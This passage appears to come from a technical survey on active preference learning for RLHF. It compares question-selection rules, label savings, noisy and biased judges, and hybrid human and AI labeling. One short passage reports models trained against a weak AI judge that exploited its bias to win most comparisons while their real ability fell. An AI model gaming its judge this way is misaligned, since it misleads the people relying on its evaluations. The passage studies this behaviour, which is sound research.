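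Expected information gain separates what the reward models do not know from what people disagree about. If model $m$ of $M$ gives the first answer a probability $p_m$, and $\bar p$ is the average, the gain is

$$H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)$$

where $H$ is the entropy in bits. If every model predicts 50%, the judge's choice is unpredictable but the gain is zero, since the models already agree that people are evenly split. If half of them predict 90% and half predict 10%, the average is still 50% but the gain is 0.53 bits. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), this rule also tends to produce questions that people find easier, because the gain is larger when the judge is surer of her choice.

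Double Thompson sampling is meant only to find the best answer. It draws one reward model at random and takes the answer that model ranks first, then keeps drawing until another model ranks a different answer first. The judge then compares the two answers. Poor answers seldom come up, because few of the models rank them first.

Optimal experimental design, a method from statistics, can choose comparisons without an ensemble. If scores are linear in known features, each comparison narrows the confidence intervals of all pairs with similar feature differences. A D-optimal design chooses comparisons to minimize the volume of the confidence region for the feature weights, and a G-optimal design chooses them to minimize the widest interval of any pair.

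### A wide interval that needs no question

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that both designs consider how wide an interval is and ignore where it lies. Suppose a learner has these estimates for three pairs among four answers:

| Pair | Estimated lead of the first answer | Half-width | Interval | Half-width minus size of lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
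| A and B | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.5 to 0.7 | 0.5 |
| A and C | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3.5 | −0.5 |
| C and D | 0.1 | 1.1 | −1.0 to 1.2 | 1.0 |

The whole interval for A and C lies above zero, so A is better and another judgment would almost certainly not change the ranking. A rule based only on width would still select this pair, because its interval is the widest. Zhao and Jun's rule selects the pair with the largest number in the last column, which is how far the interval must shrink before it excludes zero.

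That pair is C and D. Their rule suits their goal, which is a reward model that ranks every pair correctly. A developer who only wants the model to give the best answer should ask about A and B, since C and D are both worse than A. Double Thompson sampling would usually ask about A and B too.

Considering an interval's position as well as its width can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose 99 of 100 unrelated pairs have a lead of 1 and the other has a lead of 0.1. Zhao and Jun prove that a rule based on widths alone needs on the order of 10,000 labels to rank them all, while their rule needs about 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. The widths-only rule needs more because it keeps asking about pairs it could already rank.

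### How many labels does selection save?

Dwaracherla and colleagues tested the rules on Gemini Nano, a small Google language model. The model generated 100 answers to each prompt, and the learner chose two for a simulator to compare. The simulator was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro and trained on human comparisons. After every 32 comparisons, the learner updated an ensemble of ten small networks. To score the learner, they had it pick the best of 100 new answers to each of 2,048 unseen prompts and measured how often the simulator preferred its pick to an ordinary answer from Gemini Nano.

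Double Thompson sampling did best, averaged over five runs. It needed about a tenth as many comparisons to match the level that randomly drawn pairs reached after 30,000. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind, perhaps because it kept refining its estimates of answers already known to be poor. The experiment did not train the language model itself.

Asghari and colleagues did train the language model, using the nine-billion-parameter Gemma and 200,000 varied prompts. Their learner used infomax over 100 networks and updated the language model after every 64 judgments. With fewer than 20,000 simulated judgments, it matched a standard offline method that had 200,000. This tenfold reduction reflects two changes, because the offline method drew its pairs at random and took them all from the starting model. Learning online with random pairs also beat the offline method by a wide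 margin, so selection accounts for only part of the reduction. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold reduction at a million judgments, but this extrapolates a fitted curve.

Other experiments showed little or no gain. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested online DPO on four models of up to seven billion parameters. Its selection rule picked the prompts on which the model's answers varied most, then the pairs with the largest predicted difference in quality. The rule had no consistent advantage over random pairs and took about 20 times as long per round. It did prevent some failures: with one judge, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 points on general ability tests when trained on random pairs, with huge variation between runs, but lost nothing when trained on selected pairs. The rule doesn't use an ensemble, so we can conclude little from these results about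 infomax or double Thompson sampling.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, tested those rules too. Thirty language models answered each prompt, each rule chose a pair, and a large language model judged it. The researchers then trained an eight-billion-parameter model with DPO on the chosen pairs, and separately trained a reward model on them. The table shows the gains over the untrained model, where differences below 0.008 in the DPO column and 0.02 in the last column may be noise:

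| Rule | Answers judged per prompt | Gain with DPO | Gain for the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Infomax | 2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Best and worst of all answers | 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | 2 | 0.120 | 0.339 |

DeltaUCB picks the pair of answers with the largest possible difference in score, measured from the upper end of one answer's interval to the lower end of the other's. With this rule, or a similar one based on Thompson sampling, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs trained a better model than 60,000 random pairs. The reduction was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs.

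Double Thompson sampling did badly here because it compared two strong answers. Such comparisons help to find the best answer, but DPO learns from the contrast between a preferred and a rejected answer, which is weak and noisy when the two are close in quality. Rules for choosing the most informative question can therefore produce poor training data. Wide gaps in quality were also easy to find among answers from 30 different models. In the experiments of Oh and colleagues, a single model wrote all the answers, which may be why their preference for large gaps helped so little.

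Choosing questions well also depends on good uncertainty estimates. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), selected questions clearly beat random ones with three ways of estimating uncertainty, including an ensemble, but not with two others, one of which was the paper's own method. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025), models that grade each step of a solution did clearly better when trained on 256,000 selected examples than on 256,000 random ones with labels from the same source.

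### Judges who disagree or miss the error

When the simulator used by Dwaracherla and colleagues was asked twice which of two answers was better, it made the same choice only about 62% of the time. A judge who picks one of the answers with a probability of about 75% would repeat herself that often. Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute most of this noise to differences between people. Close pairs take the most judgments to settle. In one example, the simulator preferred one answer 57.5% of the time. By Hoeffding's inequality, it would take about 330 judgments of that pair alone to be 95% sure which answer is preferred. A reward model needs fewer because it also learns from similar pairs.

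Real judges are also inconsistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) showed each pair of answers to two people, in opposite orders. The judges often disagreed on hard pairs, and their preferences were sometimes cyclic, favoring A over B, B over C and C over A. If some judges are more reliable than others, a learner can choose whom to ask as well as what to ask, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) suggests.

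Preferences can also change while the learner is asking about them. In the simulations in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024), questions chosen by active learning did better than random ones when preferences were stable, but the advantage shrank as the changes in preferences grew.

More judgments average out noise, but they do not correct an error that most judges share. Asghari and colleagues show an answer to a school problem about walking speeds in which the equations are right but a slip in the algebra gives a distance of about 33 km instead of 50. If most judges miss the slip, further judgments only make the reward model more confident in the wrong ranking. The members of the ensemble then agree, so none of the four rules would select the pair again. Asghari and colleagues expect comparisons to become too hard for people as answers grow more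 complex, and suggest having an AI system explain why one answer is better and a person check the explanation.

### Sending only the doubtful pairs to people

AI judges are cheap but make errors. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared five of them with two people on 30 pairs of texts that differed in formatting. The people chose the version with headings and bullet points 57% of the time, and four of the five AI judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often. The sample is small. A language model can easily learn to exploit such a bias during training. When Oh and colleagues trained models against a weak AI judge, some won over 90% of its comparisons while their scores on general ability tests fell by more than 10 points.

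Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, use people to correct an AI judge:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels.
2. The researchers rank the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with the label.
3. Where it disagrees most strongly, they reverse the label without asking anyone. People label the doubtful pairs just above these.
4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each counted several times, and on the pairs where the old model agreed most. The cycle then repeats.

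They ran this on a quarter of each dataset and used the final reward model to label the rest. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations, agreement with human choices rose from 74.7% to 89.6% when people labeled 6% of the pairs. On the TL;DR summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% when people labeled 7%. If a human judgment cost $1 and an AI judgment cost one cent, labeling 100,000 pairs this way would cost about $7,000 instead of $100,000, plus the computing time for several reward models.

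They then trained language models with DPO on each set of labels. Another AI judge measured how often the results beat the starting model:

| Source of labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with people labeling random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with people labeling doubtful pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Xu and colleagues think their method beat fully human labels because it left out many noisy ones. The human labels came from existing datasets, so the experiment did not test whether people judge doubtful pairs as reliably as others. The method could also miss a consistent bias. If GPT-4o always favored one style, the reward model would learn to favor it too, and those pairs would look easy. To guard against this, the researchers have people check a sample of the easy pairs, less than 0.1% of the data.

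*CoAct* (2026) divides the labeling in a similar way while the language model trains. In each round, people label the pairs that a selection rule picks, and the system adds labels it generates itself.

A few human labels can also correct an AI judge's totals. Suppose the judge prefers a new model in 55% of comparisons. On a small sample with human labels, it agreed with people in 80% of the cases where they preferred the new model and 70% where they preferred the old one. The corrected figure is $(0.55+0.70-1)/(0.80+0.70-1)$, or 50%, so the new model is no better. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) works out when this gives a more precise result than having people judge the test cases directly. AI judgments are nearly free, so it is easy to collect many of them, and most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the size of the human sample.

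### Buying labels or exploring optimistically

A selection rule can choose only among answers the language model has written. An answer the model gives once in 1,000 times has a 1.6% chance of appearing among 16 samples. An optimistic bonus of 0.5 with a KL penalty of strength 0.1, as in the earlier example, raises that chance to about 89%. The bonus shrinks only as people judge answers, so a developer with few labels can resolve the uncertainty about only a few of the new answers that a large bonus produces. The known guarantees for optimistic preference training are also weak. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) notes that earlier bounds grow exponentially with some parameters of the problem, and proposes a different way of sampling answers that avoids this.

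With paid judges, developers can use both, because exploration costs only the price of the labels. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) treats feedback from online users as a separate problem, in which the learner has to give good answers while it explores. Suppose a new kind of answer is worse than the usual one by $\Delta$. By the same arithmetic as for Krueger and colleagues' two arms, finding this out with labels bought at a price $c$ each costs about $c/\Delta^2$, while trying the new answers on users loses about $1/\Delta$ in answer quality. If $c$ is measured in the same units as $\Delta$, buying labels is better when $c$ is less than $\Delta$.

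With $c=0.1$ and $\Delta=0.5$, the labels cost 0.4 and exploring on users costs 2. With $\Delta=0.02$, the labels cost 250 and exploring costs 50. So paid judges are the better choice for answers that might be much worse, and users are the better choice for fine distinctions. This assumes that users' reactions are as informative as paid judgments, which is doubtful for errors that take effort to notice.
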